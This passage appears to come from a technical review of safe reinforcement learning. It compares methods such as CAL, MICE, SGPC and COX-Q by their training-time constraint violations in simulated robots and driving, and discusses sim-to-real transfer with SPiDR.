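*GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, explains that WCSAC mainly addresses policies that meet the cost limit on average but have some episodes with very high costs. WCSAC's margin also compensates for a low estimate of the mean cost, but its size depends on the predicted variance, which describes how much outcomes differ, and not on how wrong the estimate is. A critic that has seen very few contacts will predict both a low mean and a low variance, so the margin will be small even though the mean is underestimated.

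*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC updates its multiplier from the critic's own estimate of risk, so if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, when it has the least data, the penalty stays too small and the policy breaks the limit.

The formula also assumes a normal distribution, which can make its estimates too high or too low. For the earlier policy that wedges the robot for 1,000 steps in 2% of episodes, the mean is 20 contacts per episode and the standard deviation is 140. The formula gives an average of 266 contacts for the worst 10% of episodes, but the true average is 200. For the worst 1%, it gives 393, but the true average is 1,000. A later version of WCSAC avoids the normal assumption by predicting the quantiles of the cost distribution, but it still needs enough examples of rare events.

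*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* tested the normal version of WCSAC on four simulated running robots, with three seeds per task and a limit of 25 on the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. It met the limit on every seed for two robots, the half-cheetah and the ant. The test used a fixed multiplier of 5 and measured cost after training, so it shows that the tail estimate can work but provides little evidence about the feedback problem during learning.

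### An ensemble of critics and a damped multiplier

Wu and colleagues base their margin on the critic's uncertainty instead. Their method, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains four to six cost critics on the same data, each with different initial weights. In place of a single estimate it uses

Q_U = mean of the critics + k · standard deviation of the critics

The critics should agree where data are plentiful, so the margin should be small there. Suppose six critics predict 19, 21, 22, 24, 25 and 27 contacts. Their mean is 23 and their standard deviation is 2.6. Q_U is then 24.3 for k = 0.5, the value used in most of the experiments, and 28.3 for k = 2.

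If the true cost is 27, only the larger k is enough. Disagreement among the critics also cannot reveal an error they all share. In a button-pressing task with rare costs, Q_U did not overestimate the cost early in training, although it is designed to. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from sparse costs.

A permanent margin would also cost reward, because the policy would stop short of the true limit. CAL therefore adds a second component, the augmented Lagrangian, to steady the policy so that the critics can learn about the region around it. The objective becomes

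Q_r − λ(Q_U − d) − (κ/2)(Q_U − d)²

where Q_r is the estimated return and κ is a constant. When λ + κ(Q_U − d) is zero or less, the algorithm maximises return alone. Otherwise this expression is the effective weight on cost. It has the same form as the proportional term in PID control, with the estimate Q_U in place of the measured cost. With λ = 0.5 and κ = 0.02, the weight is 0.6 at an estimated 30 contacts and 0.4 at an estimated 20. Squeezing past the crate then scores −0.6 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, without any wait for the multiplier to change.

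Wu and colleagues prove that if κ is large enough, the policy and multiplier move less and less near a local optimum. The proof assumes continuous time and concerns stability. It does not show that the policies along the way meet the cost limit.

### CAL's results

The experiments compared CAL with WCSAC, CVPO and a PID Lagrangian version of SAC on Safety Gym tasks and on tasks where robots run under a speed limit. Each result covers six seeds. CAL performed best with little data, after 100,000 to 500,000 steps depending on the task. It reached about the same return as the best of five on-policy methods that trained for 5 million steps.

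Wu and colleagues also plot the cost of training episodes for each quarter of a run. In two tasks they examine closely, the cost became steadier and moved closer to the limit as the run went on. Removing either component made the results worse. With k = 0, violations rose considerably, and in two tasks the policy still exceeded the limit at the end. Without the quadratic term, cost and reward oscillated severely.

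CAL usually makes 20 training updates per step of experience, far more than most off-policy methods. Giving the other methods more updates raised their reward but did not help them keep to the limit, so the number of updates alone does not explain CAL's advantage. Part of the advantage in the speed-limit tasks may come from the cost signal, which was the robot's speed itself, so every step was informative. Li and colleagues found that when the cost is only 0 or 1, that many updates quickly make CAL too cautious, so they reduced the number to one.

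CAL has also run on a live advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers. Each bidding policy stayed fixed for a week, and the constraint was a target return on investment for each advertiser. In the first week, CAL and four other methods all had violation rates between 30% and 32%, so CAL's conservative critic gave no visible protection. By the fourth week, CAL's rate was 17%, compared with 20% to 23% for the others, and its bids brought in more than twice as much money.

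### The same bias in on-policy learning

Underestimation also occurs without a replay buffer. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured it in two on-policy methods, CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. They compared the cost critic's values with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critics' values were consistently too low in several tasks.

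In CPO, an underestimate of cost is harmful when it is larger near danger, because moving towards the danger then appears to add less cost than it does. An equal underestimate in every state would do little harm, because CPO measures its current total cost from the batch, and a constant error in V_C shifts every advantage by the same amount, which leaves the cost gradient unchanged. Gao and colleagues attribute the bias to selection, but their measurements would also fit a critic that is slow to learn about rare costs.

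Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an extra cost in states that resemble earlier unsafe ones. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited, in a compressed form that roughly preserves distances.
2. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states.
3. It gives each neighbour at distance l a similarity of 0.001/(l² + 0.001), adds up the ten similarities and takes the square root.
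4. It normalises the result, multiplies it by a weight β and adds it to the ordinary cost when it trains the critic.

Before normalisation, the extra cost is 3.2 for a state identical to ten stored ones, about 0.95 for a state at a distance of 0.1 from all ten, and 0.1 at a distance of 1. Like the cost shaping in CPO, the extra cost warns the robot before contact, but it relies on stored examples rather than a trained predictor of danger.

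The weight β rises when the critic's estimate is too low and falls when it is too high. To determine which, MICE approximates the true value from the costs of episodes run with the current policy. Li and colleagues consider an off-policy version possible in principle, but it would also need episodes from the current policy.

MICE also has a worst-case bound for each update, which is CPO's bound minus the discounted total of the extra cost. With the settings in the experiments, CPO's error term is again about 1,400 times ε_C, so subtracting a few contacts barely changes the bound. The subtracted amount also shrinks, because the update for β includes a factor γⁿ that tends to zero as the number of updates n grows. The proof that the critic converges to the right values relies on this shrinkage, so the theory cannot provide both a lasting margin and an unbiased critic.

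The experimental results are stronger. Over 10 million steps and six seeds, with a cost limit of 25, MICE had fewer violations than the methods it was compared with in four navigation tasks, and it kept its average cost within the limit throughout training in four speed-limit tasks. The critic's bias also moved close to zero. A simpler remedy, taking the higher of two cost critics' estimates, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

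In a further test, Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Return fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. This suggests that raising estimates by the same amount everywhere is not enough, since a constant gives the policy no information about which states to avoid.

### A nearby safer action as a training target

In the familiar Lagrangian cycle, the multiplier falls once the policy is back within the limit, and the policy then crosses the limit again. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses this with a safety-guiding policy constraint, which adds a second source of pressure that does not fall when the policy returns within the limit.

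For each stored state in a training batch, the algorithm generates small random changes to the policy's action, usually 15 for running robots and 63 for navigation. It then chooses the change Δa, which may be zero, that minimises

w · |Δa| + max(0, Q_C(s, a + Δa) − ĝ − d)

where w is a weight and |Δa| is the total size of the change. Suppose the predicted cost is 31 contacts and the limit is 25, so that leaving the action alone scores 6. With w = 5, a change of 0.1 that lowers the prediction to 27 scores 2.5, while a change of 0.3 that lowers it to 24 scores 1.5. The algorithm selects the second change and trains the policy network to move towards the changed action.

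A separate multiplier sets the strength of this pull. It rises whenever the search finds a safer action and otherwise stays the same. If the policy leaves the safe region again, the pull resumes at full strength.

The term ĝ corrects the critic's average bias. It is the critic's mean prediction over a batch minus the mean cost measured in the latest episodes. If the critic underestimates the cost, ĝ is negative and the corrected cost rises. Liu, Zhang and Cong acknowledge that this correction is a heuristic, because the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time. ĝ is also a single number, so it cannot correct an error that is larger near the crates than elsewhere.

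Unlike the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, SGPC never changes the action the robot carries out. The robot executes the unsafe action while its policy learns the safer one, so SGPC can shorten a period of violations but cannot prevent a particular collision.

Liu, Zhang and Cong trained five seeds on each of eight tasks, four for 1 million steps and four for 3 million, then ran 100 test episodes per seed. The table gives the average test costs for a limit of 25. CUP is an on-policy method that improves reward and then projects the policy back towards the limit.

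| Task | SAC-Lag | SAC with SGPC | CPO | CUP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, speed limit | 22.1 | 7.0 | 35.2 | 51.5 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 195.3 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 17.8 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 17.1 | 4.0 | 61.1 | 10.9 |
| Walker, speed limit | 27.1 | 1.5 | 44.9 | 119.4 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 13.8 |
| Point mass, goal | 21.3 | 12.6 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| Car, goal | 25.9 | 13.0 | 29.6 | 11.9 |
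| Point mass, button | 26.9 | 14.4 | 31.1 | 24.4 |

SGPC brought the average cost within the limit in every task, usually without a large loss of reward. With the walker, the return rose from 921 to 2,831. SGPC also kept the average cost within limits of 15 and 5 in the four tasks tested at those levels. However, in the point-mass goal task with a limit of 25, the cost had a mean of 12.6 and a standard deviation of 16.7, so some episodes probably exceeded the limit. The learning curves also plot cost during testing, so they do not show how much cost the robots incurred while gathering data.

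### Optimistic exploration with two objectives

The methods so far improve the critic or the target policy. Exploration needs a remedy of its own, and the more active the exploration, the greater the need. Optimistic actor-critic, an off-policy method without a cost limit, shifts each action towards where the reward might be highest. If the target policy draws actions from a normal distribution with mean μ_T and covariance Σ, the exploring policy uses the mean

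μ_E = μ_T + ηΣg, with η = √(2δ / gᵀΣg)

where g is the gradient of an optimistic estimate of return, and δ limits the KL divergence between the two policies.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this idea to costs with a method called ORAC. ORAC favours actions with a high upper bound on reward and a low lower bound on cost. In a grid world, this kept WCSAC from settling on a poor policy. But a low lower bound only means that the cost *might* be low, and the agent has to try the action to find out. According to the paper, ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and aims for safe policies at deployment.

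COX-Q, the method of Li and colleagues, adds two restrictions. One concerns the direction of exploration. Write g_r for the gradient of the optimistic return and g_c for the gradient of the optimistic cost. If the predicted cost is within the limit, COX-Q follows g_r. If it is above the limit, COX-Q starts from the Lagrangian direction g_r − λg_c and checks two conditions:

g_rᵀΣg ≥ 0 and g_cᵀΣg ≤ 0

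In COX-Q, a small step must not lower the estimated return or raise the estimated cost. If the step's direction fails either condition, COX-Q uses the nearest direction that meets both.

Suppose an action consists of speed and steering, with equal noise in each, so we can leave Σ out of the directions. Let g_r = (4, 0), g_c = (3, 4) and λ = 0.4. The Lagrangian direction is (2.8, −1.6), and its dot product with g_c is 8.4 − 6.4 = 2. This is positive, so the step would raise the predicted cost even though the robot is already over the limit. COX-Q subtracts 2/25 of g_c and gets (2.56, −1.92), whose dot product with g_c is zero. The robot still tries driving faster, but it steers further left to offset the predicted cost of the extra speed.

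### Limiting the length of the exploratory step

The second restriction limits the step length. Let r be the limit minus the mean predicted cost, and s the rise in that cost per unit of step length. If s is negative, COX-Q takes the full step, η. If s is positive and r is zero or negative, it takes no step. Otherwise it takes a step of η or r/s, whichever is smaller. For example, with a converted limit of 2.5, a predicted cost of 2.2 and a rise of 0.2 per unit, a full step of 2 would raise the predicted cost to 2.6, so COX-Q shortens the step to 1.5.

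This rule limits the cost of one exploratory action followed by the target policy, but the robot explores at every step. If the target policy's expected cost is 2.2 and each exploratory action adds the permitted 0.3, the discounted total with γ = 0.99 is 2.2 + 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 32.2, far above the limit of 2.5. COX-Q lets every step use all of the unused limit, whereas the Lyapunov condition for continuous actions avoids this problem by allowing each step only a share 1 − γ of it, which is a hundredth here.

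COX-Q therefore also adjusts the maximum step based on the average cost of recent records, shrinking it when recent costs exceed the limit. The printed formula would do the reverse, but the accompanying description makes the intention clear. Like a Lagrangian multiplier, this control responds to costs the robot has already incurred.

Li and colleagues also state that their method assumes accurate cost estimates and does not control the training cost effectively when the critic is unreliable, especially early in training. COX-Q reduces the bias with five critics that each predict a range of quantiles. It discards the lowest quantiles of the cost estimate in the speed-limit tasks and uses a worst-case estimate like WCSAC's in navigation.

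### COX-Q's velocity and navigation results

In Safe Velocity, four simulated robots run under a speed limit and incur a cost of 1 for each step above it. COX-Q's average training cost over ten seeds levelled off near or below the cost limit, most clearly in the middle and late stages, and its test cost soon fell almost to zero. The competing methods had higher training costs in at least one task. The humanoid provides little evidence, because none of the competing methods made it run fast enough to reach the speed limit. The paper's main text gives the cost limit as 5 per episode but its appendix gives 25, so it is unclear how strict the test was.

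A comparison of COX-Q with and without its exploration rule supports the rule in these tasks. Both ORAC-style exploration and COX-Q's rule raised the training cost compared with using the same critics without optimistic exploration, but COX-Q kept the increase within the limit.

The five Safe Navigation tasks are closer to the example of the robot in the cluttered room. A point robot or a car must reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 10 per episode. Over ten seeds, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other off-policy methods, with the clearest advantage in three of the harder tasks. Its training and test costs both exceeded the limit early in training but ended below it.

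The exploration rule had almost no effect in navigation, where COX-Q, ORAC-style exploration and the same critics without optimistic exploration performed similarly. Reward and cost gradients conflicted in less than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in less than 2% in the pushing task. The critic also underestimated cost during those steps because contacts were rare. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, the main obstacle is underestimation, not exploration. The rule applied more often in their driving tasks, where a cost limit close to zero made gradient conflicts more frequent.

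This result limits how much exploration rules can help a robot among obstacles. A rule that relies on the critic's estimates of danger cannot avoid a danger the critic has not yet learned, and the critic can learn it only from data in which the robot touches an obstacle.

### Whether on-policy methods meet the limit naturally

Li and colleagues say that the limit should apply to both training and testing, and that this requirement is "naturally satisfied for on-policy methods". On-policy methods use the same policy to gather data and to learn, so the training and test costs are equal when the test keeps the policy's randomness. But both costs can still exceed the limit, as when a policy averages 40 contacts in training and in testing and the limit is 25.

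Their navigation experiments support the claim because the on-policy methods kept to the limit, although they earned much less reward. Other results contradict it. In Safety Gym experiments by Sikchi and colleagues, an average of 55% of CPO's policies exceeded the limit across eight tasks. Wu and colleagues trained five on-policy methods for 5 million steps, and none met the limit in every task.

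Liu, Zhang and Cong gave all methods the same amount of experience, so their results provide a further test. CPO finished above the cost limit in six of the eight tasks, CUP in two and the off-policy SAC-Lag in four. CPO and CUP were still improving in several tasks when training stopped, so they might do better with more training. But safety during training depends on whether the policy exceeds the limit while it is still learning.

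On-policy learning makes violations easier to detect. If the robot's latest 20 episodes average 40 contacts, the excess over the limit can be measured without a critic, and the policy that produced it is the one the next update will change. An off-policy method can also measure the excess by logging its behaviour policy's costs, but exploration noise may have caused part of it, and improving the target policy will not necessarily remove that part.

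## Comparing violations over a whole training run

On-policy methods usually need far more episodes than off-policy methods, so they can exceed the safety limit by less in each episode and still have a larger total violation by the end of training. Which kind of method looks safer therefore depends on whether violations are measured per episode or over the whole run.

### Three ways to count harm

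Suppose two methods train the same robot to an equally good policy, using episodes of 1,000 steps. The slow method takes 10,000 episodes and averages 25 contacts per episode. The fast method takes 1,000 episodes and averages 40 contacts per episode.

| Measure | Slow method | Fast method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contacts per episode | 25 | 40 |
| Contacts per step | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Total contacts before the policy is good enough to use | 250,000 | 40,000 |

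Only the slow method keeps to the limit of 25 contacts per episode, but it makes six times as many contacts in total as the fast method. The fast method would have to average 250 contacts per episode to match that total. The positive violation, which counts only contacts above the limit, is 0 for the slow method and 15,000 for the fast one. This measure is reasonable if contacts within the limit are harmless, but not if they dent crates, because a dented crate costs the same to replace whether or not the robot was within its limit.

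Cost per episode and cost per step can also lead to different conclusions if episodes vary in length. Suppose a supervisor ends each episode at the robot's 25th contact, after 200 steps. The robot meets the per-episode limit but makes 0.125 contacts per step, five times as many as the slow method. Over ten million steps, it would make 1.25 million contacts in 50,000 episodes.

The total depends on how good the policy must be before training stops. If the slow method had a usable policy after 1,500 episodes, it had made only 37,500 contacts by then, fewer than the fast method. Benchmarks rarely define this threshold, because they train every method for a fixed number of steps even if its policy is usable sooner.

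### CPO and Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 to measure how well agents stay within safety limits while they train. Its 18 constrained tasks combine three robots (a point mass, a car and a four-legged robot) with three jobs (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) at two densities of hazards. Ray and colleagues trained each method with a cost limit of 25 per episode and three random seeds, for 10 million steps with the point mass and the car and 100 million with the four-legged robot. Ten million steps are 10,000 episodes, so a method that stays exactly at the limit has a total cost of 250,000 per run, like the slow method above.

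"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" recommends measuring safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost of a run divided by its number of steps. Unlike total cost, the cost rate can be compared between runs of different lengths. The paper also prefers it to counting only the cost above the limit, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal risk. With a limit of 25 per 1000-step episode, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per episode over the whole run was within the limit.

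Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can hide oscillation and, over a long run, a dangerous start. For example, 1,000 episodes with 100 contacts each, followed by 9,000 with 10 each, give a cost rate of 0.019, which is within the limit. They rank every method that ends above the limit below every method that ends within it, and they compare the methods within it only after equal numbers of steps. Their ranking therefore can't show whether a method that needs fewer steps does less harm overall.

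The results are averaged over the 18 tasks and reported relative to PPO without a cost limit. The excess is how far the final policy's cost per episode is above 25.

| Method | Return | Excess over the limit | Cost rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

If PPO ended a task with 125 contacts per episode, these excesses would correspond to about 84 contacts for CPO and 27 or 28 for the Lagrangian methods. CPO's cost rate was also about two and a half times that of the Lagrangian methods. This contradicts the original CPO experiments, in which CPO followed the limit more closely than a Lagrangian baseline.

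The comparison is somewhat unfair to CPO, because Ray and colleagues left out the cost shaping used in those experiments and tuned all the methods by hand. The Lagrangian methods also stayed within the limit partly because they achieved so little. Their returns with the four-legged robot were 0.00 and 0.05, and a robot has few collisions when it hardly moves. But the same pattern appears with the point mass, which is easier to control. There TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.57 and an excess of 0.01, while CPO had a return of 1.01 and an excess of 0.35.

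### OmniSafe's results in Safety Gymnasium

All the methods in that comparison were on-policy. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, has since published results for both on-policy and off-policy methods on Safety Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25. Its *On-Policy Algorithms* gives results after 10 million steps, and its *Off-Policy Algorithms* gives them after 1 million steps for most speed-limit tasks and 3 million for the humanoid and navigation tasks.

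The on-policy results support Ray and colleagues' finding about CPO, but only for navigation. CPO met the limit in all six speed-limit tasks and exceeded it in all eight navigation tasks, where its average cost was 40. TRPO-Lagrangian averaged 29 there and PPO-Lagrangian 33, so the Lagrangian methods were closer to the limit but not reliably within it. This time, CPO's higher cost also came with no extra reward. Its average return in navigation was 7.8, compared with 8.0 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

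Two goal-reaching tasks appear in both sets of results. The table shows the final return, with the cost per episode in brackets. TD3 is a refinement of DDPG that uses two reward critics.

| Method | Steps | Point mass, goal | Car, goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 10 million | 20.5 (28.8) | 25.5 (43.3) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 18.5 (23.0) | 27.0 (26.8) |
| TRPO with PID | 10 million | 19.2 (21.4) | 25.5 (28.9) |
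| PPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 13.0 (25.8) | 13.3 (21.7) |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 3 million | 17.2 (20.3) | 22.8 (17.3) |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3 million | 21.5 (19.2) | 10.8 (22.7) |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 3 million | 25.3 (28.0) | 7.3 (33.8) |
| TD3 with PID | 3 million | 18.8 (12.2) | 27.3 (9.5) |

Li and colleagues cite the OmniSafe benchmark as evidence that off-policy methods struggle to satisfy cost limits. The speed-limit results support this. Among methods with a plain or PID Lagrangian multiplier, the five on-policy ones met the limit in 28 of 30 cases and the six off-policy ones in 22 of 36, although the on-policy methods usually had ten times as many steps. In the two goal tasks, the off-policy methods did better, meeting the limit in 9 of 12 cases compared with 4 of 10 for the on-policy methods. Individual results are very noisy. For example, SAC-Lagrangian's cost with the car has a mean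 of 22.7 and a standard deviation of 28.9.

OmniSafe's tables describe only the final policies. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmarks likewise compare only the return and cost after training. The step budgets still allow a rough estimate of total cost during training. An on-policy run that stays at the limit for 10 million steps incurs a cost of 250,000. An off-policy run of 3 million steps would need to average 83 per episode to match it. SAC without any cost limit finished at 68 in the point-mass goal task, which would total only about 203,000 if it held throughout training. The real totals could differ, since early policies may be worse than the final one and the on-policy methods may not have needed all 10 million steps.

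*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, compares seven safe methods over much longer runs of 500 million steps, with ten seeds and a limit of 25. Its simulator trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable simulators. No method was best across all tasks. The main comparison again covers only the final policies, with violations during training in an appendix. Training the example robot for as long would take 500,000 episodes and, at the limit of 25 contacts per episode, result in 12.5 million contacts.

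### Unsafe events in simulated driving

Li and colleagues counted unsafe events during training in the SMARTS driving simulator. The agent had to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway, or turn left across traffic at an intersection or a T-junction without traffic lights. They trained each method for 512,000 quarter-second steps, about 36 hours of driving, and then tested it on 2,000 runs per scenario.

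The table gives the number of collisions and departures from the road during training. The numbers in brackets show how many test runs involved a collision, a departure from the road or a serious traffic violation.

| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with PID Lagrangian (on-policy) | 3,697 (430) | 4,969 (214) | 5,513 (289) |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,570 (196) | 1,755 (53) | 1,965 (81) |
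| CAL | 1,544 (193) | 739 (24) | 1,675 (36) |
| ORAC variant | 3,215 (100) | 3,589 (19) | 3,837 (33) |
| COX-Q | 1,665 (103) | 1,123 (14) | 1,794 (21) |

The on-policy method had the most unsafe events in every scenario, two to four times as many as COX-Q. But it had only 15% to 44% more than the off-policy ORAC variant, so reusing stored data does not guarantee a low count. The ORAC variant had two to three times as many events as COX-Q, probably because of its exploration rule, since the two methods use the same kind of critics and differ mainly in how they explore. The ORAC variant was also overcautious in the overtaking test scenario, where it ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 runs, while COX-Q never did.

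CAL, which has no optimistic exploration, had the fewest events during training in all three scenarios. COX-Q had 624 more in total during training, but 115 fewer than CAL in 6,000 test runs. If these rates were accurate and the three scenarios equally common, COX-Q would make up for its extra training events after about 33,000 runs of use. A designer who plans fewer runs would do less harm by choosing CAL.

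These results come from one training run per method in each scenario. Another random seed could easily reverse small differences, such as the 8% difference between COX-Q and CAL in overtaking, though probably not the fourfold gap between COX-Q and the on-policy method at the intersection. The counts also leave out the first 5,120 steps, when the agent has learned the least. One crash every 20 steps during that period would add 256 events, a third of CAL's total at the intersection.

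The study also provides little evidence about keeping to a limit. Each unsafe event costs 10 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, so a policy within the limit may have one event in 1,000 episodes. Li and colleagues deliberately chose such a low limit to test their exploration rule. No method came close to it during training, and even in the tests, the best result was 14 events in 2,000 runs, seven times the permitted rate.

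The experiment includes only one on-policy method, and its test results suggest that it was far from fully trained after 512,000 steps. Training it to the level of the others would have caused more unsafe events, so its disadvantage on the third measure in the first table could be larger than these counts suggest. But another on-policy method, or the same one with better settings, might have learned faster.

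### Sample efficiency as a form of safety

The total harm of a training run is the average harm per step multiplied by the number of steps. A method that learns in fewer steps can therefore cause less total harm even if it causes more per step. Ray and colleagues make a related argument for replay buffers, writing that without one, a standard model-free agent must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

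An off-policy method can need so much less data that it makes fewer contacts over the whole training run, even if it makes more per episode. *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that off-policy methods matched leading on-policy methods on Safety Gym with roughly 50 times less data. If the same ratio held for the example robot, an off-policy method would need a fiftieth of the episodes. An episode of 1,000 steps can contain at most 1,000 contacts, which is 40 times the limit of 25. The off-policy method would therefore make fewer contacts in total than an on-policy method at the limit, even if it touched an obstacle at every step.

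*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* plots reward against cumulative cost to compare methods. Its off-policy method, CVPO, reached the same reward as the on-policy methods with 100 to 1,000 times less cumulative violation. However, once training had converged, the on-policy methods kept to the limit better than the other off-policy methods. As in the invented example, methods can rank differently by total harm than by compliance with the limit.

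The argument is sound when harms add up and each unit does about the same damage. If every contact chips some paint and costs one euro to repair, the slow method in the first table costs 250,000 euros and the fast one 40,000. The limit of 25 contacts is then a poor guide to which method to use. The comparison should still count harm directly, because the number of steps is only a rough proxy. COX-Q and the ORAC variant trained for the same number of steps but had very different numbers of crashes. A designer can also change how much harm a method does early on by adjusting the initial penalty on cost. In the off-policy Safety Gym experiments, reward rose sharply at first, when this penalty was still low. A higher initial penalty brings the cost to its target sooner, while a lower one allows more early exploration and may lead to a higher final reward.

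Sample efficiency helps much less when a single violation ends the project, for example because a robot injures someone and the operator shuts the programme down. Suppose a slow method would cause 1,000 such events on average during training and a fast one only 10. If the events are independent, the fast method still has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of causing none. To bring the chance of any event down to 5%, the expected number has to fall to about 0.05. To reach that level, CAL's 739 crashes at the intersection would have to fall by a factor of more than 14,000.

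The timing of violations also matters. A method that explores aggressively takes many of its risks early, so an accident may end the project before the faster learning has brought any benefit. A slower method that starts from a safe policy may at least leave the operator with a usable policy.

The argument also fails when a limit applies to every episode, because needing fewer episodes later cannot make up for exceeding the limit now. If the limit is 25 contacts, the fast method exceeds it in many episodes. The slow method may also exceed it often, since 25 is only its average.

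A designer can enforce such a cap directly by ending an episode when its cost reaches the limit. OmniSafe tested versions of PPO and TRPO that train this way, and their average cost was at most 25 in all 14 tasks. The TRPO version also had a higher average return than TRPO-Lagrangian in navigation, 10.2 compared with 8.0. But in five of the eight navigation tasks its cost was exactly 25 with no variation, so the robot reached the limit in every episode. The cap limits the harm in each episode but does not make the robot careful, and a robot that reaches the cap early can make many contacts per step. Ending episodes early also requires that stopping is safe, which may be true of a robot in a room but not of a car in moving traffic.

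## Training in simulation and training on the real system

The robots and cars in these comparisons crashed only in simulators, where crashing does no damage. A designer might therefore ignore crashes during training, choose the method that produces the best final policy, and install that policy on the real machine.

### The argument for ignoring simulated violations

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that constraint violations are not a problem in simulation, but on the real system they may damage the robot or its surroundings, or harm people. Tangri and Calliess (2026) write in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* that simulated experience is also often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to collect than real experience.

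Fast simulation removes the main disadvantage of on-policy learning, which is that it needs a lot of data. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one graphics card could train SAC for 5 million steps or PPO for 200 million in under an hour. A physical robot that takes ten steps per second would need about 230 days for 200 million steps.

The argument also weakens the case for restricting every update, as CPO does. A Lagrangian method that oscillates around the limit is good enough if the designer can pick out a feasible policy at the end, and a simulator makes that easy because it can run many test episodes. The policy that wedges the robot in 2% of episodes will usually complete a batch of 20 without doing so, but the chance that it completes 1,000 simulated episodes without doing so is about two in a billion.

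All this assumes that the simulator is accurate, that learning stops when the robot starts work, and that nothing the agent does in training affects the outside world.

### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost

Tangri and Calliess bound the difference between a policy's real cost J_C and its simulated cost J̃_C:

J_C(π) ≤ J̃_C(π) + c_max/(1−γ) · ( ε₀ + γε_T/(1−γ) )

Here c_max is the largest cost of a step, ε₀ is the total variation distance between the real and simulated starting states, and ε_T is the average distance between the real and simulated next states. Suppose the starting states match, a contact costs 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and ε_T is 0.001, so that the simulator produces the wrong next state about once in 1,000 steps. The real discounted cost can be up to 9.9 contacts higher than the simulated one. The factor 1/(1−γ)² appears for the same reason as in CPO's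 bound.

The usual remedy for differences between the simulator and the real system is domain randomisation, which trains one policy in many versions of the simulator with different friction, masses or motor strengths. However, the algorithm normally limits the average cost over these versions. Suppose 80% of simulated episodes use a floor with good grip, where the policy makes 10 contacts per episode, and the rest use a slippery floor, where it makes 60. The average is 20, within the limit of 25, but if the real floor is slippery, the robot will make 60 contacts per episode.

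SPiDR adds a penalty where the versions disagree. At each step it asks several simulators with different settings for the next state, computes the variance v(s,a) of their answers, and trains on the cost

c̃(s,a) = c(s,a) + λ·v(s,a)

Suppose the robot brakes in front of a crate and is predicted to slide 5, 10, 15 and 20 centimetres on four versions of the floor. The variance is about 31, so with λ = 0.01 it adds a penalty of 0.31 to the step, even if the robot isn't predicted to hit the crate on any of them. The policy learns to brake earlier, or to drive more slowly where the braking distance is uncertain.

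As and colleagues prove that a policy satisfying the penalised limit in simulation also satisfies the true limit in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the worst mismatch between simulator and reality. Nobody can measure that mismatch without real data, so the designer has to choose λ by judgement. Disagreement between the simulator versions also cannot reveal an error they all share, just as the cost critics in an ensemble can all be wrong together. If no version includes wheel slip, their predictions will agree even for a manoeuvre that makes the real wheels slip.

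### Transfer to a race car and a walking robot

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. They trained each policy only in simulation, then ran it in five real trials on the car or ten on the Go1. Plain domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both machines, while SPiDR met it in simulation and on both machines. SPiDR also performed the task better on the car, because the less cautious policies often overshot the target.

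The main experiments used SAC, which is off-policy. As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment with PPO, which is on-policy, and got the same result: SPiDR met the safety limit on the real robot, while plain domain randomisation met it only in simulation. This supports part of the simulation argument, since the choice between on-policy and off-policy data did not affect whether the policy was safe on the robot. It also shows that a policy can meet the limit in simulation and still violate it on the robot.

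The hardware tests were small, and a policy that fails badly in 2% of episodes has an 82% chance of getting through ten trials without such a failure. In six further tests by As and colleagues, a second, altered simulator took the place of the real system, and SPiDR met the limit in all six. In one of these, the training simulator left out some effects present in the test simulator, and SPiDR was the only method to meet the limit. The penalty can therefore help even when the simulator is incomplete, although the theory does not guarantee this.

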